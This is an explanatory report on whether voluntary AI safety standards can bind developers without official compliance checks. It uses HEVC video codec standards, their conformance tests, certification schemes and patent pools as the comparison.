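# Adopting AI safety standards without checking compliance, and what video codec standards show about it

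## What standards bodies do, and what they leave to others

A technical standard is a published document of requirements or guidance agreed on by the members of a recognised body. Standards specify such things as the dimensions of a shipping container, the strength of a ladder and how a television decodes compressed video. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory, and the organisations that write them mostly do not check who follows them.

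Some standards have spread through whole industries without inspections by the bodies that wrote them. One is HEVC, a codec (a method of compressing video and reconstructing it for the screen), which lets phones, televisions and cameras from competing manufacturers read the same compressed video. Voluntary safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to appear as well. AI developers might also follow them without inspections, but that depends on whether television makers' reasons for complying apply to AI developers, and on whether anyone can tell when an AI developer does not comply.

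### ISO, IEC and ITU-T

Three international organisations matter most here. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, brings together national standards bodies and works in almost every field. Its best-known standard is probably ISO 9001, on quality management. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. It dates from 1906 and coordinates some 30,000 experts from around 170 countries, according to Digital Watch's *International Electrotechnical Commission*. ITU-T is the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with more than 190 member states. ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations, and ITU says over 6,000 are in force.

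At ITU-T, an assembly that meets every four years chooses the topics, and study groups then write the Recommendations, according to ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2022). ITU-T prepares some information technology standards, including HEVC, jointly with ISO and IEC.

ISO develops standards through a series of votes, described on its membership page. A proposal for a new standard goes to the national bodies on the relevant committee, and it passes if a simple majority of the participating members approve it and at least five of them nominate experts. A working group then drafts the text, with its members acting as independent experts rather than national delegates. The committee comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus, and then every full ISO member may vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members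 are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If a committee has 30 participating members and 60 countries vote in all, at least 20 of the 30 must vote in favour, and 16 negative votes from any of the 60 would defeat the draft. Members have 12 weeks to vote, and an approved draft now goes straight to publication unless the committee's leaders want a further ballot, according to course material from Standards Norway (2024).

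The members vote on a project or a text in every ballot, and no one examines a product or a company at any stage.

Approving a standard also does not oblige anyone to use it. ISO and IEC cannot make laws or punish anyone. In guidance on legal statements in its standards, ISO (2019) calls the standards voluntary and notes that legislation always takes precedence over them. ITU does have treaties, but its member states deliberately kept Recommendations out of them. The regulations that govern international telecommunications are a treaty, and a reference in them to a Recommendation does not give it the same legal status. Under the treaty, operators should follow the relevant Recommendations as far as practicable. Governments can go further and write a Recommendation into national law.

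ITU says that companies generally comply with its Recommendations anyway, because the documents are of high quality and guarantee that networks can interconnect. ITU is describing its own product and gives no figure, so this is weak evidence of how many companies comply. The point about interconnection deserves more weight, because an operator that departs from the common standard may be unable to connect to neighbouring networks, whether or not anyone checks its compliance.

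### What the three bodies do about compliance

ISO says that it does not certify anything or issue certificates. Certification is an outside body's written statement that a product, process or organisation conforms to a standard, so a firm that advertises itself as "ISO certified" holds a certificate from somebody else. ISO does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Complaints about a suspected false certificate should go first to the certifier. If that fails, ISO offers to help the parties talk, but it guarantees no resolution and accepts no liability.

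Some ISO standards are not suitable for certification at all. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, contains only guidance. ANSI's *It's Crystal Clear* (2010) reports that the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ruled out accredited certification to it in 2010 and resolved that any certificate would be a misuse of the standard. The IAF was then the world association of the bodies that oversee certifiers. So a company that claims to follow an ISO standard may be following a document that nobody designed for checking compliance.

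ITU comes a little closer to checking. It runs a public database of products that conform to its Recommendations, to which vendors, laboratories and others may submit entries. A product generally needs a test by an accredited laboratory or a certificate from an accredited certifier to qualify. ITU states that its secretariat has verified the credentials of whoever submitted each entry, but has taken no part in testing or certifying the products. Detailed results are available only from the vendor. The database opened in 2014 and held just over 500 entries nine years later, according to ITU's *Product Conformity Database & Testing Laboratories Database* (2023). ITU has more than 6,000 Recommendations, so a database of that size can hardly explain why manufacturers comply with them.

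As a narrow exception, ITU organises events where members test whether their equipment works together, and its secretariat may enter products in the database after one of ITU's own test events. ITU says it holds such events because conformance makes it more likely that two devices will work together, but only a practical test with equipment from different vendors can guarantee it. ITU's own certification mark has never got beyond the planning stage, and the resolution that its assembly revised in 2024 still refers to a ["possible future ITU Mark programme"].

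IEC is the exception among the three. It administers four systems of testing and certification, which cover electrotechnical equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, electronic components and renewable energy. IEC's own staff do not test the products. IEC's *Assessing conformity* explains that thousands of laboratories issue the test reports and certificates, and that the systems are meant to let a manufacturer test a product once and sell it in many countries. Under the rules that IEC (2025) publishes for the four systems, certifiers and laboratories qualify through peer assessment. The systems must pay for themselves, partly out of annual dues from their national members. A certificate does not change the manufacturer's legal responsibilities. IEC's example shows that a standards body can organise checking when its members want it, and ISO and ITU-T leave the work to others by choice.

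### Kinds of checking, and who pays for them

A product or an organisation conforms to a standard when it meets every requirement that applies to it. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing this. The terms come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard with the number ISO/IEC 17000, which sorts the procedures by who carries them out:

- In first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, or an organisation checks itself.
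- In second-party assessment, somebody with a user's interest does the checking, such as a purchaser.
- In third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

ISO and IEC class a check as first-party, not third-party, when an outside consultant does it on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control. By that definition, an AI developer that uses outside testers and directs their work is checking itself. Regulators are among the examples of second-party assessors when they enforce consumer protection laws, because they represent the users' interest.

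A maker's statement that its own product conforms to a standard is called a declaration, and a third party's statement is called a certification. A second party's statement has no special name. None of these statements provides a legal guarantee by itself.

Accreditation is a formal finding, by a body above the certifiers, that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. It covers the certifier, so the accreditation body does not vouch directly for any product.

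A software company that wants an ISO 9001 certificate arranges its work to meet the standard, then chooses and pays a certifier. The certifier's auditors visit, read documents and interview staff, and the certifier issues the certificate if they find sufficient evidence of conformance. Another standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), also known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the rules for certifiers of this kind. It acknowledges that being paid by the client is a potential threat to the certifier's impartiality. It also states that the client remains responsible for conformance, and that an audit cannot guarantee full conformance because auditors look only at a sample of the client's system.

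The certifier may apply to an accreditation body, usually the national one, and accreditation bodies commonly charge the certifiers they assess. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated sits above the national bodies. It took over the roles of IAF and its counterpart for laboratories on January 1, 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, says the new organization's first members included 156 accreditation bodies.

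The company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. The customers who rely on the certificate do not pay for any of this directly, and they choose neither the certifier nor the accreditation body. Accreditation bodies know this problem well. Italy's, ACCREDIA (2019), drew up a table of conflicts of interest for its assessors to look for. A certifier may not own a significant stake in a company it certifies. If it has carried out a company's internal audits, it must wait two years before certifying that company. But ACCREDIA accepts a certifier that works only or mainly for one client, provided the certifier addresses the danger in its own risk analysis. The assessors then increase their surveillance and examine the balance sheet. ACCREDIA also concedes that when certifiers earn money from other services, such as supplying a company's data protection officer, its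 assessors find it almost impossible to trace this from the accounts they receive.

The single-client case could matter for AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose models. A certifier that specialised in those models would depend on very few customers from the start.

### Recognising an effect and verifying use

The committee that approves a standard does a different job from the auditor who visits a factory, though both can seem to be vouching for a product. Much of the confusion about voluntary standards comes from treating the committee's approval as if it included an audit.

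Suppose a committee writes a standard for bicycle helmets. The standard describes a test in which a tester straps the helmet to a dummy head, drops it onto a steel anvil from a set height and measures how sharply the head slows down. By approving the standard, the committee recognises an effect, meaning it accepts that a helmet which passes the test will protect a rider in a fall.

The factory that made a particular helmet in a shop may have switched to a cheaper foam last month, or printed the number of the standard on the shell without running the test. A buyer can't tell from the committee's vote whether either happened. Verifying use requires somebody to take helmets from that factory and drop them on an anvil.

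A standard's test and the checks on compliance can fail independently. If the committee's test leaves out blows that twist the head, every helmet on sale may pass honestly and still protect riders less than they suppose. If the test is excellent but no one runs it, the standard's number on the shell is little evidence that the helmet would pass. A committee vote is also a rather indirect way to recognise an effect, since two-thirds of the members can agree because of careful experiments or out of habit.

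Researchers might show that a training technique makes AI models less likely to help with dangerous requests, and a committee might then write the technique into a standard. A customer who knows this still does not know whether the developer of the model she uses applied the technique. ISO and ITU-T do not check this, so any pressure on developers to conform has to come from elsewhere.

### The argument from codecs

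The history of codecs suggests that it can. The argument has four premises:

1. Codec standards became near-universal although their authors checked nobody.
2. Identifiable pressures outside the standards bodies brought this about.
3. The same pressures, or substitutes for them, act on AI developers.
4. People can test conformance to a safety standard well enough for those pressures to work.

Conclusion: AI safety standards can bind in practice without official checks.

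A standard "binds in practice" if ignoring it hurts a company, for example through lost sales or a lost contract, even though no official punishes the company. The conclusion is therefore about whether developers use a standard. A standard could bind every developer in this sense and still do little for safety if the committee that approved it was wrong about its effect.

The first premise is the least controversial, but it needs two qualifications. The bodies behind HEVC do no checking themselves, but they publish material that manufacturers can use to test their own decoders. "Near-universal" also describes some codecs better than others. On the second premise, few people would deny that compatibility mattered, since a television that cannot read the common format is hard to sell. It is more debatable how much patent licences and test marks added.

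Most of the disagreement concerns the other two premises. A chatbot does not have to follow the same safety procedures as its rivals to work, so AI developers may not face the strongest pressure that television makers do. Those who accept the third premise have to point to substitutes, such as demands from large customers or insurers, or a law that refers to the standard. The fourth premise is disputed because an engineer can compare a decoder's output with the correct output, while many requirements in AI safety standards concern how a company manages risk, or how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried yet. The two disputes are independent. Customers may badly want safe models and have no way to tell which developers conform, and a reliable test would change little if no customer, insurer or court asked for the result.

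## What it means to conform to HEVC

High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC) specifies a decoder's correct output down to every brightness value in every picture, so an engineer can test a decoder by comparing its output with the correct one. ITU-T publishes the standard as Recommendation H.265, and ISO and IEC publish the matching text as ISO/IEC 23008-2. Their joint team designed it as the successor to AVC (Advanced Video Coding), a codec widely used for high-definition broadcasts, Blu-ray discs and video calls. *Overview of the High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC) Standard* (Sullivan, Ohm and colleagues, 2012) gives the main goal as cutting the bit rate, the number of bits per second of video, by about half at equal perceived quality. The first edition appeared in April 2013, and the text has kept growing. ISO/IEC's *High efficiency video coding* (2025) runs to 916 pages, and ITU-T's *High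 efficiency video coding* (2026) is the eleventh edition of H.265.

### How HEVC compresses video

Uncompressed high-definition video at 60 pictures a second takes about 1.5 billion bits per second. An HEVC encoder typically reduces this in four steps:

1. Prediction. The encoder divides each picture into blocks and predicts each block from material it has already coded, either in the same picture or in another one. When it copies from another picture, it records a motion vector, which gives the position of the area to copy.
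2. Transform. It subtracts the prediction from the real block and converts the difference into coefficients. Each coefficient measures how much of one pattern, coarse or fine, the difference contains.
3. Quantisation. It rounds the coefficients to multiples of a step size, and this is where detail goes missing. HEVC has 52 settings for the step, and raising the setting by six doubles it.
4. Entropy coding. It packs the coefficients, motion vectors and other choices into a bitstream, spending fewer bits on the likelier values.

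The decoder reads the bitstream, makes the same predictions and adds the differences back. It then smooths the result and stores the finished picture, because later pictures may copy from it.

As Sullivan and colleagues explain, an encoder contains a duplicate of the decoder's processing loop so that it can predict from the same imperfect pictures that the decoder will have. It cannot predict from the original pictures because the decoder never receives them. The scheme works only if the duplicate loop and the viewer's decoder compute the same numbers.

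### What the standard fixes

HEVC's requirements cover the bitstream and the decoding process. Every conforming decoder has to produce the same output from the same conforming bitstream. Engineers decide how their encoder produces its bitstream, and Sullivan and colleagues present this as a deliberate limit on the standard's scope, which lets companies balance compression against cost and time to market. A phone's encoder might search only briefly for a good prediction to save battery, while a film service's encoder might search for hours, and both can produce conforming bitstreams.

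A cheap phone does not need to decode cinema-quality video, so HEVC divides conformance into profiles, levels and tiers. A profile is a set of coding tools. The original Main profile allows 8 bits for each sample (a single brightness or colour value), Main 10 allows up to 10, and Main Still Picture covers single images. A level limits the picture size, the number of samples per second and the bit rate, which determine how much processing power and memory a decoder needs. Levels 4 and above also have two tiers, a Main tier for most uses and a High tier that permits higher bit rates. Sullivan and colleagues list 13 levels, five of which appear below with a common format that fits each.

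| Level | Largest picture (brightness samples) | Most brightness samples per second | Highest bit rate, Main tier | Highest bit rate, High tier | A format that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 983,040 | 33,177,600 | 10 Mbit/s | none | 1280×720, 30 pictures/s |
| 4 | 2,228,224 | 66,846,720 | 12 Mbit/s | 30 Mbit/s | 1920×1080, 30 pictures/s |
| 4.1 | 2,228,224 | 133,693,440 | 20 Mbit/s | 50 Mbit/s | 1920×1080, 60 pictures/s |
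| 5.1 | 8,912,896 | 534,773,760 | 40 Mbit/s | 160 Mbit/s | 3840×2160, 60 pictures/s |
| 6.2 | 35,651,584 | 4,278,190,080 | 240 Mbit/s | 800 Mbit/s | 7680×4320, 120 pictures/s |

These labels make a claim of conformance quite precise. A manufacturer that advertises a Main 10 decoder at level 5.1, Main tier, is claiming that the device can decode every Main 10 bitstream at that level or any lower level of the tier.

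HEVC requires more of decoders than of encoders. A decoder must support all the tools in its profile, because its maker cannot know which ones other people's encoders will use. An encoder need not use any particular tool, as long as the bitstreams it produces follow the rules.

### How the conformance tests work

Work on the tests began before the team had finished the standard. *HEVC conformance testing draft 1* (Suzuki, Sullivan and Wan, 2012) set out most of the present procedure in October 2012. Its three editors worked for Sony, Microsoft and Broadcom, so they came from the industry that would have to pass the tests. ITU-T publishes the tests as H.265.1, and ISO and IEC publish the matching text as *Conformance specification for HEVC* (2018), whose 126 pages mostly describe individual test bitstreams.

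The tests rely on a reference decoder, part of a software package that the standards bodies publish alongside HEVC. ISO/IEC's *Reference software for high efficiency video coding* (2017) suggests that engineers can study the package, use it as a starting point for their own products or test against it. Nobody has to use it in a product, and where the software and the written standard disagree, the written standard takes precedence.

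An engineer tests a bitstream by running it through the reference decoder, and the bitstream passes if the decoder reports no errors. ISO/IEC warns that a pass gives "only a strong presumption" of conformance. This presumption does not cover the parts of the standard on buffering and timing or on accompanying metadata, and a more thorough check may require other software. Bitstreams known to have been damaged in transmission are not suitable for the test, since the damage is likely to make them fail.

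Decoders need a different procedure because they have to handle whatever bitstreams other people's encoders produce. The standards bodies supply a collection of test bitstreams. Each comes with a short description, a trace of the decoding results, and usually either the correct pictures or a hash of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a large amount of data, and it almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. If neither pictures nor hashes are included, the tester generates the correct pictures with the reference decoder.

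Most of the bitstreams each concentrate on one part of the decoder. One group uses all 35 methods of predicting a block from its neighbours in the same picture, for each of seven combinations of block size and sample type, which makes 245 cases. Another group varies the number of candidates from which a block may inherit its motion vector, from one to five. Others contain motion vectors that point beyond the edge of the picture, or that are too large to store in 16 bits unless the decoder trims them. Ordinary video might rarely produce such cases, so a decoder could fail on them for months before anyone noticed.

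The static test checks the decoded pictures. The tester decodes every bitstream listed for the decoder's profile, tier and level, and compares the result with the reference decoder's output. Every sample must have exactly the right value, and the pictures must come out in the right order. A decoder that passes with every bitstream qualifies for a claim of "output order conformance".

The dynamic test also checks timing, because a television must decode pictures fast enough as well as correctly. It uses a model called the hypothetical reference decoder, in which compressed data flows into a buffer at a set rate and the decoder removes one picture at a time on a schedule. Some test bitstreams specify the schedule. For the rest, the tester assumes the highest bit rate and the largest buffer that the level permits. At level 4.1 in the Main tier, the buffer holds 20 million bits, which is one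 second of data at the highest rate. The model decoder therefore removes the first picture after one second, when the buffer is full, and the others at regular intervals, for example every 1/25 of a second. The decoder under test must output all its samples at the times that follow from this schedule, and the buffer must neither overflow nor run empty. A decoder that passes both the static and the dynamic test may claim "output timing conformance".

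The standard does not cover what happens on the screen. If a television sharpens the picture or delays it slightly after decoding, a tester has to capture the decoder's output before that happens.

Outsiders often cannot run the static test. ISO/IEC concedes that a finished product may have no connection through which anyone can read the decoded samples, in which case the manufacturer should run the test during development. The most demanding check in the procedure therefore tends to be a first-party assessment, and the procedure has no step at which the manufacturer reports its results to ISO, IEC or ITU-T. A rival checking the claim would have to rely on what appears on the screen, where only some faults are obvious.

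### Why the match must be exact

Every sample must agree because an error of one brightness level, which no viewer could spot, can accumulate when each picture is predicted from the previous one. As a toy example, suppose a camera films a plain grey wall with a brightness of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The encoder codes the first picture on its own, and the decoder reproduces it correctly. Nothing moves afterwards, so for each new picture the bitstream contains little more than an instruction to copy the previous one. Suppose the decoder is faulty and rounds the result one level too low each time it copies. The wall then has a brightness of 127 in the second picture, 126 in the third, and 128 − n after n predicted pictures. After 30 predicted pictures, about a second of video, its brightness is 98, which is visibly too dark.

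The encoder sends no correction because its copy of the decoding loop still holds the value 128. The wall keeps darkening until the encoder next codes a picture without reference to earlier ones, and then the wall's value jumps back to 128.

Despite this fault, the decoder would pass a more lenient test that allowed differences of up to two levels and covered only the first three pictures. It fails the exact comparison at the second picture. Real faults are rarely as regular as this one, and some would partly cancel out, but any error in a stored picture can spread to the pictures that copy from it.

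Requiring exact agreement from manufacturers is also reasonable. HEVC defines its transforms in whole numbers and specifies when a decoder must reduce intermediate results to 16 bits, so two correct decoders should produce identical output. Testers never have to judge how much error is acceptable, a judgment that is much harder to avoid when testing an AI model's safety.

### What the tests can miss

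ITU-T (2018) describes the tests in H.265.1 as non-exhaustive, and exhaustive testing would be practically impossible. A high-definition picture contains 510 blocks of the largest size, 64 by 64 samples. If an encoder made just one yes-or-no choice for each block, there would be about 10^153 ways to code a single picture, and real encoders make many choices per block. Test bitstreams can cover only a tiny fraction of these possibilities, so a decoder may handle every tool correctly in isolation and still fail on a combination that no test bitstream contains.

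The bitstreams, which companies contributed, can also be wrong. Parabola Research's *Conformance* (2013) describes the checks that Parabola, which sells software for analysing HEVC, ran on the 98 candidates available in April 2013. Seventeen shared an error from the reference encoder that had produced them. The error involved pictures at which a decoder should be able to start playing, and which may not depend on other pictures. Another bitstream broke a rule about block sizes. These were early candidates, and the checks were meant to find such errors, but a manufacturer that had treated the reference software as infallible would have copied a mistake. MPEG, the ISO and IEC group that worked on HEVC with ITU-T's experts, later published a report of known defects in the first version of the conformance specification. Like the corrections in new editions of the standard, the report exists because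 people found mistakes when they used what others had written.

Three of the 98 candidate bitstreams deliberately violated the draft standard by setting a certain flag to 1. The draft required the flag to be 0 and reserved 1 for extensions that the team expected to add later. A decoder built in 2013 should skip extension data, because otherwise any television could fail when broadcasters adopted a newer edition. Parabola Research points out that only a bitstream that violates the current edition can show whether a decoder does this. HEVC did later gain extensions, and according to ITU-T, the second version of H.265.1 added tests for scalable and 3D video, among other things, and the third added tests for screen content.

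Several companies and institutes sell further tests. *Conformance testing up to Main 10 Profile, Level 5.1*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, advertises a set that includes stress tests and "pathological" bitstreams, which show how a decoder handles errors. The institute argues that HEVC allows far more variation in bitstreams than earlier codecs did, and that a maker who discovers an incompatibility late may have to update or replace products. Allegro DVT's *Sirius Elementary Streams* offers chip and television makers bitstreams that test worst-case decoding speed, and promises that this will spare them expensive redesigns. Intel (2016) sells a set with pictures as small as 4 by 4 samples.

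Argon Design went further and generated its bitstreams directly from the text of the standard. *Argon Streams provides comprehensive coverage for HEVC Validation*, published by Electronic Specifier, reports that the package includes a tool that measures how much of the specification a set of bitstreams exercises. The article's claim that the suite tests the complete space of valid bitstreams can't be literally true, for the reason given above, but bitstreams that together reach every part of the specification would still be a considerable improvement on a collection assembled from many companies' contributions.

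These descriptions are all sales material and don't show how many faults the extra tests catch. They are better evidence of what manufacturers want. Imagination Technologies, which designs chips for other companies to build, licensed Argon's bitstreams to check its own HEVC decoder, according to Digital TV News' *Argon Design licenses HEVC/H.265 streams to Imagination Technologies*. It could run them again after every change to the design. No standards body asked it to. So at least some companies will pay for more assurance than the official tests provide, even though they may never share the results outside the company.

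### Conformance and picture quality

A product can conform to HEVC and still produce poor pictures, though people often assume otherwise. The decoder tests establish that a decoder faithfully reconstructs whatever a bitstream describes, which may be a poor picture. An encoder that turned every film into a plain grey rectangle would conform as long as its bitstreams obeyed the rules. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that "even crude encoding techniques" count as conforming. ISO/IEC likewise explains that an encoder's conformance concerns only the format of its bitstreams and guarantees no level of quality. The reference encoder's pictures illustrate what a conforming encoder can achieve, but they don't set a standard for quality, and a commercial product may do better or worse.

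The joint team that developed HEVC measured quality separately, in what it called verification tests. Tan, Mrak and colleagues explain in *HEVC subjective video quality test results* that most earlier comparisons with AVC had relied on formulas that calculate the difference between the original and the compressed picture. These formulas are easy to apply but only indicate what people will perceive, so the team also had viewers judge the quality. It compared HEVC's Main profile with AVC's High profile at four resolutions, coding each sequence at several levels of quality, to find how many bits each codec needed for viewers to find the results comparable.

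| Resolution | Average bit-rate saving of HEVC over AVC |
|---|---|
| 480p | 52% |
| 720p | 56% |
| 1080p | 62% |
| Ultra-high definition | 64% |

At the average saving for ultra-high-definition video, a programme that needs 20 Mbit/s with AVC would need about 7 Mbit/s with HEVC. The saving grows with picture size, probably in part because HEVC can use blocks of up to 64 by 64 samples, while AVC is limited to 16 by 16. HEVC met the original goal of needing no more than half the bits in 86% of the test cases. Viewers rated HEVC more favourably than the formulas had predicted, which suggests that a comparison based on formulas alone would have understated the improvement.

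The results warrant some caution because the team was testing its own work. Sullivan and Ohm, who wrote the overview of the standard, also co-wrote the paper. The test measured savings only for particular encoders and video sequences. A camera maker could sell an HEVC encoder that saves 20% over AVC, or nothing, and it would conform just as well as the one tested.

The verification tests therefore gave good reason to believe that HEVC can deliver the same perceived quality with less than half the bits. They did not check any manufacturer's use of HEVC, because the viewers were judging codecs rather than products. Finding out how well a particular camera compresses video requires testing that camera.

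## Why manufacturers follow codec standards: compatibility, patent licences and test marks

ISO, IEC and ITU-T do nothing to a television maker whose HEVC decoder fails the official tests, or who never runs them. The pressure on makers comes from others. Customers want televisions that play the videos they can get, patent owners demand royalties from companies that sell decoders, and the owners of some logos reserve them for products that have passed a test. These pressures are separate, so a maker can satisfy one completely and ignore the others.

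### Compatibility

An inequality of the kind economists use to study deterrence describes the maker's choice. Let c be the cost of complying with a standard and b the maker's own gain from complying, such as extra sales. Let p be the chance that somebody catches a maker who doesn't comply, and F the penalty. A maker who complies ends up with b − c. A maker who doesn't comply saves the cost and gives up the gain, but on average loses pF. Complying pays when b − c is greater than −pF, or in other words when

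c < b + pF

Suppose a working HEVC decoder costs the maker 1 per television and adds 10 to what the maker earns from the set. If nobody inspects anything, p is 0 and the condition becomes 1 < 10, so the maker complies out of self-interest, whatever the fine. If the decoder added nothing to earnings, b would be 0 and the maker would comply only if pF exceeded 1. An inspectorate that caught one offender in twenty would then have to fine the maker more than 20 per television.

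The gain from compatibility is large for codecs because a television has to play video that other companies have encoded. No single maker can persuade every broadcaster, disc publisher and streaming service to switch to a private format. Encoder makers need compatibility too, since a camera is of little use if its recordings play only on that camera. ITU, ISO and IEC share a patent policy that gives worldwide compatibility as the objective of their standards.

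So b depends on what everyone else does. Suppose the gain is proportional to the share of video available in HEVC and reaches 10 when all video is in HEVC. If complying costs 1, it is worthwhile only once that share passes 10%. Below that, each company would rather wait for the others, even if all of them would be better off after the change. Compatibility therefore does more to keep an industry on a standard than to get it to adopt one. HEVC had some help at the start because engineers from companies such as Sony and Broadcom worked on it, and because a streaming service that halves its bit rate saves money on every viewer who already has a decoder.

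Compatibility also involves a good deal of checking, done by buyers rather than officials. If a television cannot decode a popular channel, its owner sees a broken picture, returns the set and perhaps writes an angry review. The maker's gain of 10 from complying comes largely from avoiding such losses. That gain would be much smaller if buyers could not tell a good decoder from a bad one, however much the difference mattered to them.

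The condition also applies to each requirement separately, so a maker may meet some requirements and not others. Suppose a decoder works except for one rare combination of coding tools, and that fixing the fault would cost 1 but leaving it would lose the maker only 0.2 in sales. With no inspections, the maker leaves the fault in. A 5% chance of a penalty of 20 would raise the expected loss by 1, to 1.2, and the maker would fix the fault. Official checks could therefore still improve decoders slightly, even in an industry that conforms very well without them.

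Makers often fix even faults that affect only rarely used coding tools, because a broadcaster might start using those tools after millions of sets are already in people's homes. That risk helps explain why chip designers buy test bitstreams that no standards body requires. Compatibility gives makers no comparable reason to build an efficient encoder, because a bitstream that wastes half its bits plays just as well on other companies' televisions.

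### Patents that no maker can avoid

A patent is standard-essential if nobody can implement the standard without infringing it. If HEVC requires a particular way of predicting motion and a company has patented it, every HEVC decoder uses that company's invention. A television maker can design around the patent only by departing from the standard, and then its televisions fail to play some videos.

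This gives patent owners a strong bargaining position once an industry has adopted a standard. In the example above, complying leaves the maker 9 better off (10 minus 1). The owner of a single essential patent could therefore demand almost 9 and the maker would still prefer to keep HEVC. HEVC has many patent owners, and each could try to do this.

ITU, ISO and IEC try to prevent this by asking for promises in advance. Under their common policy, anyone who takes part in writing a standard should disclose any patents or patent applications they know of that might bear on it. The patent holder then files a declaration that chooses one of three options:

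1. It will license the patent free of charge, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
2. It will license the patent on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and may charge for it.
3. It will do neither.

If a holder chooses the last option, the standard may not include anything that depends on the patent. The bodies can thus keep a technology out of a standard, but they don't supervise what holders charge for the technology they let in. The policy doesn't define a "reasonable" price, and it leaves negotiations to the parties. Lawyers usually abbreviate the promise as RAND, or FRAND when "fair" is added.

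The bodies do not verify that a declared patent is essential, or even valid. Guidelines that ITU (2018) published for all three organisations tell them to stay out of evaluating patents, negotiating licences and settling disputes. Committees may discuss whether to include patented material but may not take a position on whether a patent is essential. Participants need not search their own files for relevant patents. The bodies do not certify that the public databases of declarations are accurate or complete, and the guidelines compare the databases to a flag that alerts users to contact the patent holders. A newer edition has replaced these guidelines, though ITU's *Modification to the Guidelines on application of the common patent policy* (2022) states that the changes have no impact on ITU.

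A manufacturer who consults the databases may therefore find patents that HEVC does not require and miss others that it does. The standards bodies leave it to others to check the patents, as they do with products.

### What a patent pool checks

Most makers could not realistically negotiate over each patent. Access Advance, which administers licences for video codecs, says its HEVC Advance programme covers over 29,000 patents. The programme is a patent pool, in which many owners license their patents together at one published rate. The maker signs one agreement, reports its sales and pays, and the administrator divides the money among the owners.

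Patent pools check whether patents are essential to the standard. According to Access Advance's *HEVC Advance Program Overview* (2026), two American law firms evaluate the patents, with help from firms in other countries. To join, a patent owner needs at least one essential claim, and the published list matches essential claims to the sections of HEVC they cover. Each essential patent earns its owner points, up to a limit for each family of related patents, and the points determine the owner's share of the royalties. The other members have a reason to want weak patents kept out, because each additional point reduces their own shares. But the lawyers compare patents with the text of the standard, so they don't need to examine the televisions that use it.

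A pool's licence determines whether the pool also checks products. MPEG LA's *AVC Patent Portfolio License* (2007) is an agreement between a pool administrator and the software company DivX, covering HEVC's predecessor, AVC. DivX had to report how many AVC products it sold and in which countries it made and sold them, and an employee had to certify the figures. The administrator could send in an independent accountant, normally no more than once a year, "for the sole purpose of verifying the amounts due and payable". If the accountant found that DivX had underpaid by more than 5%, DivX had to pay for the audit as well as the shortfall.

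The agreement names four breaches for which the administrator may end the licence, without ruling out others:

- failing to pay or to report sales
- failing to keep proper records or to let the auditor see them
- refusing to license one's own essential patents in return
- leaving out a required notice to customers

A company could sell a decoder that garbled every tenth picture and still pass the audit, as long as it had counted its sales correctly. One clause does limit the licence to the parts of a product that comply with AVC, so a maker may lose protection for any part that departs from the standard. But the accountant examines books and records, and is unlikely to find such a departure in them. Sisvel's *VP9 Sublicense Agreement*, a licence for another codec, also defines the "Necessary Records" as books and records.

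The published terms for HEVC have the same emphasis. Access Advance's overview, *HEVC Advance Patent Pool*, warns licensees that they will owe royalties if an audit finds unreported sales of certain devices. The programme offers lower rates to companies that are "In-Compliance", a term that refers to whether the company and its affiliates are meeting their licence obligations, not to how their decoders perform. Companies that put the HEVC Advance logo on all their licensed products or packaging also get a 10% discount. The overview mentions no test for using the logo, so a shopper who sees it on a box may reasonably infer that the maker has a licence, but can't tell from it how well the product decodes video.

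### What a licence costs

A laptop maker's bill shows how the pool encourages payment. The rates below, which Access Advance published for July 2026, apply to laptops sold in the United States, the European Union, Japan and some other countries, mostly rich ones. Rates elsewhere are half as high. The totals assume that the company sells no phones, and they exclude a $25,000 annual credit for compliant licensees.

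| Licensee's status | Rate per laptop | Royalty on 10 million laptops | Royalty on 60 million laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance, with logo | $0.50 | $5.00 million | $30.0 million |
| In compliance, without logo | $0.555 | $5.55 million | $30.0 million (capped) |
| Not in compliance | $0.667 | $6.67 million | $40.0 million |

The annual royalty on laptops is capped at $30 million, but only for companies that comply with the licence. A company that sells 60 million laptops and breaks the terms for a whole year pays about $10 million more than a compliant company with the same sales. In the notation used earlier, p comes from the audits and part of F comes from the higher rate. Both apply to reporting and paying royalties, so a company with a faulty decoder pays the same rate as one with a perfect decoder.

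The royalty rate also depends on when a company signs. Access Advance postponed a 25% increase for new licensees until after June 30, 2026 (*Provides New Licensees the Opportunity to Join at Current Royalty Rates*, 2026). If the July rate for laptops includes the full increase, companies that signed by June 30 pay $0.40 per laptop.

A manufacturer may need more than one licence. A second HEVC pool, now called VCL Advance, charges nothing for a company's first 100,000 units each year and $0.30 for each further unit in the richer group of countries, up to $30 million. For 10 million laptops, that is 9.9 million × $0.30, or $2.97 million. With the $5 million for HEVC Advance, the total is almost $8 million, or about 80 cents a laptop. This is an upper estimate because some patents are in both pools, and under Access Advance's *HEVC Advance Duplicate Royalty Policy* (2022), a company with both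 licences can have its payments adjusted when the same patent owner would otherwise collect twice.

For years the two pools had rival administrators. MPEG LA ran the second pool, and its *HEVC Patent Portfolio License Briefing* (2022) listed a price of $0.20 a unit, with a cap of $25 million. The pool later passed to Via Licensing Alliance, and Access Advance bought it on December 15, 2025. A manufacturer can still take either licence or both, but one company now owns the administrators of both.

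Even with both licences, a maker may not have rights to every patent it needs. Patent owners join a pool voluntarily and can leave. VCL Advance lists Samsung and NEC among the owners that have left, although companies licensed before an owner's departure keep their rights to its patents. VCL Advance also says that it cannot guarantee that its licence includes every essential patent, and that licensees may have to negotiate separately with other owners.

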